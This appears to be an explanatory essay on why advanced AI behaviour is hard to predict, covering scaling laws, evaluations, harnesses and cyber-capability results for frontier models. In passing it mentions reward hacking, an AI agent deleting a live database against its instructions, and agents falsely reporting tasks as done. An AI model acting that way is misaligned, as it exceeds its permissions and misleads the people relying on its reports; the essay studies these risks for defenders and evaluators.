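# The unpredictability of advanced AI: what it means for attackers and defenders

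## What unpredictability means for people who build, use or defend against AI

Developers of advanced AI often cannot predict what a new system will be able to do, how it will behave in untested settings, or what effects its behaviour will have. This uncertainty affects anyone who relies on such a system, including attackers, who must guess what it will accomplish. Defenders must guess what attackers could do with AI and what it might do without an attacker. A defender here is anyone who must anticipate or limit harm from AI, including developers, testers, governments and possible victims.

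### From training to agents

Much of the difficulty comes from how developers make these systems. In ordinary software, a programmer writes out what the computer should do in each case, but developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes the process. Developers start with a network of simple processing units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. They feed it billions or trillions of examples and set it a task such as predicting the next word of a text. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a later stage, called post-training, people or automatic checks score the network's outputs, and the algorithm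 adjusts the connections to favour outputs that score well. The resulting model is essentially a very long list of numbers.

That list of numbers has no line that reads "ask before deleting a file". If a model does ask, it is because training happened to produce numbers with that effect. Researchers can find out whether a model will ask by inspecting the numbers, which they can so far do only roughly, or by running the model and watching. The training target is also only a stand-in for what developers want. Predicting the next word overlaps with being helpful but isn't the same, and a model can learn to get a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can forecast some things well. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas, predict a model's average training error from its size, data and computing power, but knowing the average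 error is not enough to tell which abilities the model will have.

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model that uses tools to complete a task over many steps. The software around the model, called its harness, turns the model's output into an action, such as moving a file, and feeds the result back as input for the next step. The agent's behavior therefore depends on the model, the harness, the instructions of the operator (whoever set it to work) and everything it encounters during the task. An error at one step becomes part of the input for the next, and there may be no person checking the steps as they happen.

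Suppose a furniture maker has a shared drive with 40,000 files, gathered over fifteen years. The office manager gives an AI agent access and tells it only to remove the duplicates and put everything else in sensible folders. Nobody means any harm, but the manager still can't predict what the drive will look like in the morning, for several quite different reasons.

### Can it, will it, and what then?

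One reason concerns capability, meaning what a system can do under favourable conditions. The usual way to find out whether the agent can tell a true duplicate from two versions of a contract that differ in a single clause is an evaluation, a structured test. Evaluations are better at showing that an ability exists than that it doesn't. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. An agent that fails on a practice folder may succeed with clearer instructions. Drawing out a model's full capability is called elicitation.

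Propensity is how often a system does something when it could. The furniture maker's agent, for example, can delete files for good, move them to an archive, or stop and ask. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) show in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* why propensity needs different mathematics from capability. In a standard model of test-taking, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In that model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. Too much of a propensity, however, can be as bad as too little. An agent that is too reluctant to delete leaves the clutter, and one that is too ready to delete throws away the contracts. They therefore multiply in a second, mirrored curve, which makes success likely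 only when the propensity falls inside a band. When they pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion, the propensities they estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that models' general capability was largely unrelated to their tendency to behave safely under pressure. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice has providers consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. One such propensity is the tendency to hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact. In the furniture maker's case, a hallucination might be a report that all the duplicates are gone when half of them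 are still there.

An agent's actions can also cause unexpected harm even when the agent does nothing wrong. Suppose it finds a spreadsheet of overtime hours in a folder called "misc" and moves it to "Payroll". The payroll program still reads from "misc", so nobody gets overtime pay on Friday. The agent had the capability, and few people would object to its propensity to put files where they seem to belong. The harm came from a link between two pieces of software that the manager had forgotten. Other systems can also limit the harm an agent does, as when it deletes the only working copy of a contract and last night's backup restores it within minutes.

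The size of the harm therefore needs its own estimate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compute risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity when it does. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would look fine on average. One of the incidents they cite is close to the invented case. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live company database although its instructions forbade it.

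### Unpredictable to whom?

Unpredictability makes more sense as a relation between an agent and somebody trying to predict it than as a property of the agent alone. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines an AI system's unpredictability relative to a family of prediction methods with fixed amounts of data, computing power and time. It is the smallest average error that any method in the family can achieve. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have a success rate of 62.5%, so a passenger who knows nothing about the road can't tell them apart. For one car, a forecaster who knows only how winding the road is can predict quite well which trips will fail. For another, the forecaster also needs to know about the fog. For the last two, simple formulas that use both facts still predict badly.

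Under this definition, we can also choose what to predict. Passengers want to know whether the car will arrive, and have little need to predict every turn of the wheel. Similarly, the office manager may be able to predict that no files will disappear without knowing how the agent will name the folders.

A developer, an attacker and a defender facing the same model are uncertain about different things, and to different degrees. The developer has test results and knows what went into training but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, often keeps much of this private. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. But the developer has never seen the furniture maker's drive. An attacker with a rented account can't see the developer's records, but can try the model out and knows the intended target. The developer may change the model next week or close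 the account, though neither is a concern with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A defender with neither test results nor an account may not know which model an attacker will use, in which harness, or against whom. The defender's advantage is knowing the local system, such as where the backups are and which program reads which folder.

"Nobody could have predicted it" is therefore a strong claim. Often somebody had the relevant evidence and the person who needed it did not.

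### Chance and ignorance

Some uncertainty would remain even for a very well-informed predictor. A forecaster who knows that a coin lands heads exactly 70% of the time still can't be sure how the next toss will land. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calculates that the best possible forecast for this coin averages 0.21 on a common scoring rule where 0 is perfect. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so knowing the exact odds improves the score only a little.

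Whether to call such a case chance or ignorance depends on the predictor. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until someone knows the full physical state of the coin. In practice, the useful test is whether you learn anything more by repeating the trial.

When an AI's behaviour varies by chance, you can estimate the odds of each outcome by repeating the task. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the same tasks five times each, and switched off deliberate randomness wherever the developer allowed it. Results still varied. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because it is perfectly predictable. An agent that succeeds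 in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, and many models were sensitive to rewording, so "tidy the drive" and "clean up the drive" might produce different results.

An average error rate doesn't show whether an agent repeats the same mistakes or makes different ones each time. Suppose one agent misfiles every scanned receipt, and these make up a tenth of all files, while another misfiles a different random tenth on each run. Their error rates are the same, but after one run a manager can predict only the first agent's mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by splitting a model's error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. Most of its tests used at least 30 answers per question. The share of error that came from variance grew as models reasoned longer or took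 more actions. The models date from 2025, so the exact shares may have changed since, but the finding is directly relevant to agents, whose tasks are long.

This kind of variation can at least be measured. If 300 practice runs lose no file, the manager can be about 95% confident that the true rate on similar runs is below one in a hundred. But at a rate of one in a hundred, there is still roughly an 87% chance that at least one of 200 runs will lose a file.

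All of that depends on the live runs being similar to the practice runs. Suppose every file in the practice folder belongs to the test account, while the files on the live drive belong to sixty different employees. Three hundred practice runs then contain no information about whether the agent will delete somebody else's file without asking, and neither would three million. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general point with a two-region example. In the first region, where all the data come from, the labels are fair coin flips. In the second, a hidden bit fixes the label. No amount of data from the first region reduces a forecaster's uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second removes it entirely. The manager could get the missing observation by putting one colleague's file in the practice folder, or a few if the agent's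 behaviour varies.

Textbooks usually define ignorance, as opposed to chance, as the uncertainty that more data removes. Young's result shows that this definition is wrong unless it specifies which data. A slight overlap between the two regions doesn't help much either. If one practice run in a thousand involves a colleague's file, the manager will probably learn nothing about such cases from a hundred runs. She also can't rely on agreement among several forecasting models trained on the same runs, because Young also proves that their disagreement can shrink to zero while the ignorance does not shrink at all.

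### Outcomes nobody has listed

The manager at least knew to wonder about colleagues' files, so she could write "deletes someone else's file" on a list of possible outcomes and leave the probability blank. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can quantify, and this outcome would count as uncertainty. The missing overtime pay, however, had no probability, known or unknown, because it was not on the list.

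The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this predicament limited awareness. In their example, an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, is spreading in 1920s Australia, and a conservationist considers releasing a moth that might eat it. The conservationist lists two possibilities: the moth eats the cactus, or it doesn't and the effort is wasted. The list omits the possibility that the moth eats native plants. The moth did in fact destroy the cactus, but other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly.

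Testing is a weaker remedy here than it was for the colleagues' files. A trial on a full copy of the drive would reveal the payroll failure only if someone had also connected the payroll program to the copy, and anyone who thought to do that would already have the failure on the list. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people with limited awareness can still predict that they will become aware of new possibilities, though not which ones, and that they learn from experience where to expect this. Two such places are a drive with fifteen years of files that other programs may depend on and a new AI system with access to tools it did not have during testing.

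### Which surprises matter to an attacker, and which to a defender

If an attacker's plan depends on an exploit, a working method of using a software flaw to make a system do what it should not, an AI agent can upset the plan by failing to produce one, refusing to, or falsely reporting success. A false report may do the most harm to the plan, because the attacker goes on to act on it. Actions beyond the instructions also matter, because they can alert the victim or expose the operator. Variation between runs matters more when a failed attempt would have worse consequences for the attacker. An agent that turns out more capable than expected helps the attacker, but is a poor basis for a plan.

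Defenders lose little when an attacker's agent fails, but they are in danger when it is more capable than they expected. A defender's threat model, an account of who might attack, how, and to what effect, includes an estimate of uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with an AI system than without it. If evaluations understated what the model can do, precautions based on that estimate will be too weak. Rare propensities also matter more to defenders. As a group they face every run by every operator, so an event too rare for one attacker to care about may happen somewhere each day. Unanticipated outcomes can upset an attacker's plan, but many of them leave its aim intact and affect other people, including people the attacker never thought about. Defenders who use agents themselves, for example to watch a network for intruders, also have to worry, as attackers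 do, that those agents will fail or give false reports.

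## Why new abilities can arrive unforecast

Scaling laws predict a model's average error much better than its particular abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of this contrast and compared it to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day.

Three-digit addition is one example. The AI company OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 in several sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Average error falls smoothly over such a range of sizes, with no change that would have shown that the ability to add was about to appear.

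Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI developer Anthropic, argued that predictable improvement drives investment in larger models. A company can calculate how much computing power it needs to reduce a model's error by a given amount, and lower error tends to bring better performance on average, so a larger model is a fairly safe investment. But the company doesn't know which abilities the model will have, and some may be harmful. Some abilities stay unknown even after training, because a model accepts any input and nobody has tried most of them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players then found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

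### What a scaling law predicts

In the form that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, use, a scaling law is

L(C) = αC⁻ᵝ + γ

Here L is the loss, the usual measure of a model's error, averaged over many predictions. The loss for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a loss of 0 means a probability of 100% and a loss of 2 means about 14%. C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The constant γ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, for instance because nobody could predict every next word of a text. The size of the rest depends on α, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

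Researchers estimate α, β and γ from small models, then insert the C of the large model they plan to train. With β at 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing cuts what remains of the removable part by about 11%. The gains are slow but regular. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves have held while computing power grew more than ten-million-fold.

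Three-digit sums make up a tiny share of the text that L averages over, so a model can go from failing nearly all of them to solving most of them while L hardly changes. Models with equal averages can also differ in ability. Xu and colleagues found that on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions, smaller models could outscore larger ones with the same training loss.

### How steady progress can look sudden

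One simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. Suppose an agent must get every step of such a task right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the task with probability p³². In the table, the error rate per step halves from each row to the next.

| Errors per step | Success per step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.08% |
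| 10% | 90% | 3% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 44% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 67% |

At 99% per step, the agent completes the task about 72% of the time. Measured by single steps, it has gone from good to very good, but someone who counted only finished tasks would see it go from nearly useless to fairly dependable. That person would also get little warning, because an agent with a 90% success rate per step has about a 70% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

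Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it drops to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. This is about 7 steps when p is 90%, 69 when it is 99%, and 693 when it is 99.9%. Gains that look negligible on a test of short questions can therefore multiply the length of task that an agent can handle.

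The formula assumes that every step has the same success rate, that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real tasks break all of these assumptions. An agent that puts a contract in the wrong folder may notice and move it back, and an operator may let it try again, so the true completion rate can be higher than the formula predicts. Uneven difficulty can make it lower. If an agent always completes 31 of a task's 32 steps but completes the other only 10% of the time, its average success rate per step is about 97%. The formula then predicts a completion rate of 40%, but the true rate is 10%. Progress on that one step could make the whole ability appear at once.

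A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them at every turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain different shares of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Accuracy still declined somewhat when the record was fully correct, which suggests that long inputs cause a separate difficulty. Larger models were no less prone to repeat their mistakes, but reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, largely avoided this. One of them, OpenAI's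 GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open-weight reasoning models, giving them short and long versions of the same problem. When the task asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse on the opening steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to consult. A success rate measured on short tasks may therefore overestimate how well a model will do the same steps in a longer task.

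Results combined from many different tasks are also easy to misread. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the usual curve of success against task length cannot show such a decline. Suppose an agent never fails at half of all tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the others. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and about 56% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from hour to hour, though it is constant within every task, because the tasks the agent has not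 yet failed are increasingly the easy ones.

There is evidence of such a mixture. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has run many tasks several times. Zhao cites an analysis of those data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that averages 50% on tasks of some length may be nearly certain to complete some of them and nearly certain to fail others. Forecasting its success on a new task of that length requires knowing which kind of task it is.

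### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. In each case scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it.

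Even an informed forecast can be wrong. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that changing the model's design or training objective might help. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same broad design with about three times as many parameters, and it did better than chance without those changes.

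Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness came from how researchers scored the models. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Meta's on Llama 3 in support of the same side, as evidence that results from small models can predict the abilities of large ones. In the addition example, suppose the answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently of the others. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers then correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. If a nearly correct answer earns no credit, the scores hide most of the early progress.

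Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. For six of their emergent tasks they also measured the loss on the correct answers, and it improved steadily even among models that scored near chance. But they did not accept scoring as the whole explanation. Sudden jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer has no parts that could earn partial credit, and the steady improvement in loss did not show at what model size the scores would rise sharply.

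The second objection matters more for forecasting. It is easier to show afterwards that some quantity rose gradually than to choose that quantity beforehand and know what level of it will be enough. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) also note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that changing the scoring removes the jump in some cases but not in others.

### Forecasting test scores

Performance on a particular task often does not follow a smooth curve. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend. Results also depended on details of the set-up. On a quiz of common-sense questions, one research group's models improved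 smoothly with scale, while another group's improved and then declined.

These were fits of one simple curve to each task, and better methods exist. Xu and colleagues, at the Chinese company ByteDance, start from the observation that a benchmark mixes questions of very different difficulty. They had small models answer every question 100 times and grouped the questions by how success changed with model size. For each group they fitted the curve

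accuracy = g + (1 − g) · exp(−aC⁻ᵇ − c)

where g is the score from pure guessing, a and b set how accuracy grows with computing power C, and c keeps the curve below 100%. They set aside groups with no usable trend, extended the curves of the rest, and estimated the score on the full benchmark from those. Using eight smaller models, they predicted the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55 percentage points. Their worst error was 2.68 points, while the worst errors of the four rival methods ranged from 6 to 13. When they carried the same groups of questions over to a model with a different architecture, the average error doubled to 3.11 points and the worst rose to 8.11.

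*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the records of other models' training runs. The network forecasts the rest of a new run from the first fifth. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for a standard curve, even though the curve was given the model's true future loss. Its margins of error were also about right, since ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. On unfamiliar families of models, the standard curve's error was about four times as high as on familiar ones.

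A forecasting error of two percentage points is small for a developer checking whether a training run is going well, but it can greatly change the predicted chance of completing a long task. If a forecast puts success per step at 97% and the true rate is 99%, the chance of completing 32 steps is 72%, when the forecaster expected 38%.

The methods also need a lot of information. To get from the predictable questions to the full benchmark, Xu and colleagues calibrated their estimate on the results of existing models, which could be about as large as the one they were forecasting. A developer training the world's most capable model has no comparable model to use. Both groups predicted scores before post-training, which shapes much of what an agent does. The methods depend on existing tests too, so they could not forecast an ability that nobody had thought to measure, or one for which every test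 was too easy.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released only to selected partners because of its skill at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

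Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in a web browser that the browser's maker then repaired. When Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

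The target, however, was a stand-in for one part of the browser, without the protective layers that normally surround it, so the 181 successes should not be counted as working attacks on people's computers. "Not explicitly trained" describes only what Anthropic was aiming at, and a model can still learn about security from ordinary training text. In a few other tests, Mythos Preview referred to exploit walkthroughs that people had already published.

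Outside researchers soon produced harder tests, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. On ExploitGym, which contains 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15, with a two-hour limit and the main protections switched off. That is a tenfold gap, compared with roughly ninetyfold in Anthropic's browser experiment, so the size of the leap depends heavily on the test.

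A second benchmark, ExploitBench, divides the work of building an exploit into 16 parts and gives credit for each. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of 41 flaws. No other model reached that level with the standard harness, though one did so twice with its own harness. Progress on the lower levels was more gradual, and models from Opus 4.6 onwards had already got part of the way. If a graded test like this had existed in February 2026, defenders could have seen that models were getting closer. But when Mythos Preview appeared, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it.

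### The 32-step network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had a graded test in place. In The Last Ones, its simulated company network, an agent must complete 32 steps to get from a first look around to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Testers can record whether the agent finishes or how many steps it completes. They can also count how many of nine larger milestones it reaches, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) does.

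AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The advance was less abrupt when measured in steps. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

The formula for independent steps roughly relates these two measures. If an agent stops at its first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies about 97.6%, so halving the errors per step would account for the gain. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would complete about 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview about 46%. Both did worse, completing none in ten and three in ten, perhaps because some of the later steps are unusually hard, although ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck.

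AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The earlier version had always failed Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint alone would have made a defender's plans based on the first results out of date, without any new product.

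Neither range shows what would happen on a well-protected network. The agents started with network access, faced no active defenders, and faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes only that the first version could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside.

AISI had also been tracking how long a task, in human working time, the best models could complete 80% of the time on a separate set of shorter security tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the earlier rate, the length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the later rate about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. It also can't say precisely how far above trend they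 are, because only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

### Was it a leap?

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure the ability to build exploits. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

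On this measure, there was a real jump in exploit development. The trend line pointed to a model as good as Mythos Preview around November 2026, but it came in April, seven months early. That lead is consistent with the rise from two exploits to 181, because success on a task with many parts can climb steeply while the underlying skill rises more evenly. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, improved only modestly on Mythos Preview, so the jump did not immediately repeat.

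However, Epoch AI drew its trend line in hindsight. Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index came from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, neither of which was available when the model came out. The best models were already close to the maximum score on several older benchmarks, which hid the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons also used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview. A forecaster in March 2026 could therefore have drawn a trend line, but from poorer data. Even with the better data, the size of the jump remains uncertain, as the width of Epoch AI's interval shows.

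The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and a larger search finds more flaws even if the model is no better at finding them. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the security company AISLE that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that someone else has already found is easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's claim is weaker evidence than it may seem.

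The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, could compare Mythos Preview with earlier AI tools more directly, because they had reportedly already run several over their code. That code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

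Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. The result could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find. It is also weak evidence about exploit development, where the case for a leap is strongest. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws is probably fewer false alarms and better judgements of which flaws are serious, both of which reduce the work people must do to check a model's reports.

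## Why the same model does more in one setting than in another

A system can gain abilities even when the model inside it stays the same. Suppose the furniture maker's agent keeps mistaking two versions of a contract for duplicates. If the office manager gives it a tool that compares documents line by line, the agent may stop making that mistake, although no number in the model has changed. Better tools are one form of elicitation, as are clearer instructions, more computing power and further training.

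A test score therefore describes a model together with its harness, instructions, tools and computing budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits these details is really about one test set-up.

### One model, many scores

In 2024, according to *Frontier Lag*, METR found that changing the elicitation made much more difference on certain agent tasks than changing the model version. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the same period, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of software problems depending on its harness. The lowest score came from the SWE-agent harness, and a version of SWE-agent with extra tools scored 49.0%. For the newer Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, results from three harnesses all fell between 73.2% and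 77.6%.

Harnesses still matter as models improve. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a harness built for software work, and 34% with a general-purpose harness. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% with the same two. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 34 points, more than the 22-point gap between the models with either harness. The two harnesses differ in so many ways that the results don't show which difference mattered.

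No single harness suits every model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific work in both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and switching from one to the other helped some models and hurt others. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a way to separate this interaction from the average effects of model and harness. For example, model A might score 60 in the first harness and 40 in the second, while model B scores 40 and 60. Both models and both harnesses then average 50, so the averages show no difference, even though each model scores 20 points higher in the harness that suits it.

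Even the order of models on a leaderboard can depend on the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different harnesses agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, though the second figure is very imprecise (95% interval of 0.004 to 0.577). Sometimes a harness changed which tasks a model solved without improving its overall score. The top model on an accurate leaderboard may therefore not be the best choice for an operator who uses a different harness.

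### How much more computing buys

Testers usually set a model's computing budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. An agent that runs out of tokens before finishing a task fails it, even if it could have finished with more.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a token limit can lower a model's measured ability. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the best models could complete security tasks that take a human about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. AISI estimated from runs with the smaller budget that this task length doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase would take about thirteen months, so the smaller budget understated the models' ability by roughly a year of progress. The 14-hour estimate is rough because few of AISI's tasks take a human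 that long.

A cap on tokens limits an agent most on long tasks. Across AISI's security tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens an agent needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more than older ones from a larger token budget, so a fixed cap can make progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

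Extra computing brings diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes as much computing as everything before it. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The operator has to pay for the extra tokens but, according to the paper, needs no particular technical skill to use them.

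Extra computing helps much more on some tasks than on others, and on some it hardly helps at all. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared the token budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones. The larger budgets added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and about 12 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The gains varied widely between models, and the study used only 12 of the mathematics problems. On two software benchmarks whose typical budgets were already large, the gains were 1.3 and 0.3 points. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, had a typical budget of only 16,000 tokens, but a budget more than 600 times as large added just 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.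 This would fit the HealthBench result, because a model cannot check its medical advice on a patient during a test.

Prompting, steering a model's internal workings and further training each expose different parts of what it can do, according to elicitation studies summarised in *LLM Capability Limits* (2026). Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it further, so the developer's tests before release can't cover every version people will later use.

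### Five hundred tries

An operator can also run an agent again and again. If it succeeds in a fraction p of its tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.5% chance of succeeding on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 5% in ten tries, 39% in a hundred, and 92% in 500. A tester who ran the agent twenty times would most likely see no success and might conclude that it couldn't do the task.

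The 92% figure assumes that the tries are independent, which they rarely are. A success rate is usually an average over many tasks. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance per try on one task in ten and no chance on the other nine. Its average is still 0.5%, but if someone picks one of these tasks at random and runs the agent on it 500 times, the chance of at least one success is only about 10%. For a given average rate, differences between tasks always lower this chance, as long as the tries at each task are independent of one another. Most of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, which suggests that such differences are large.

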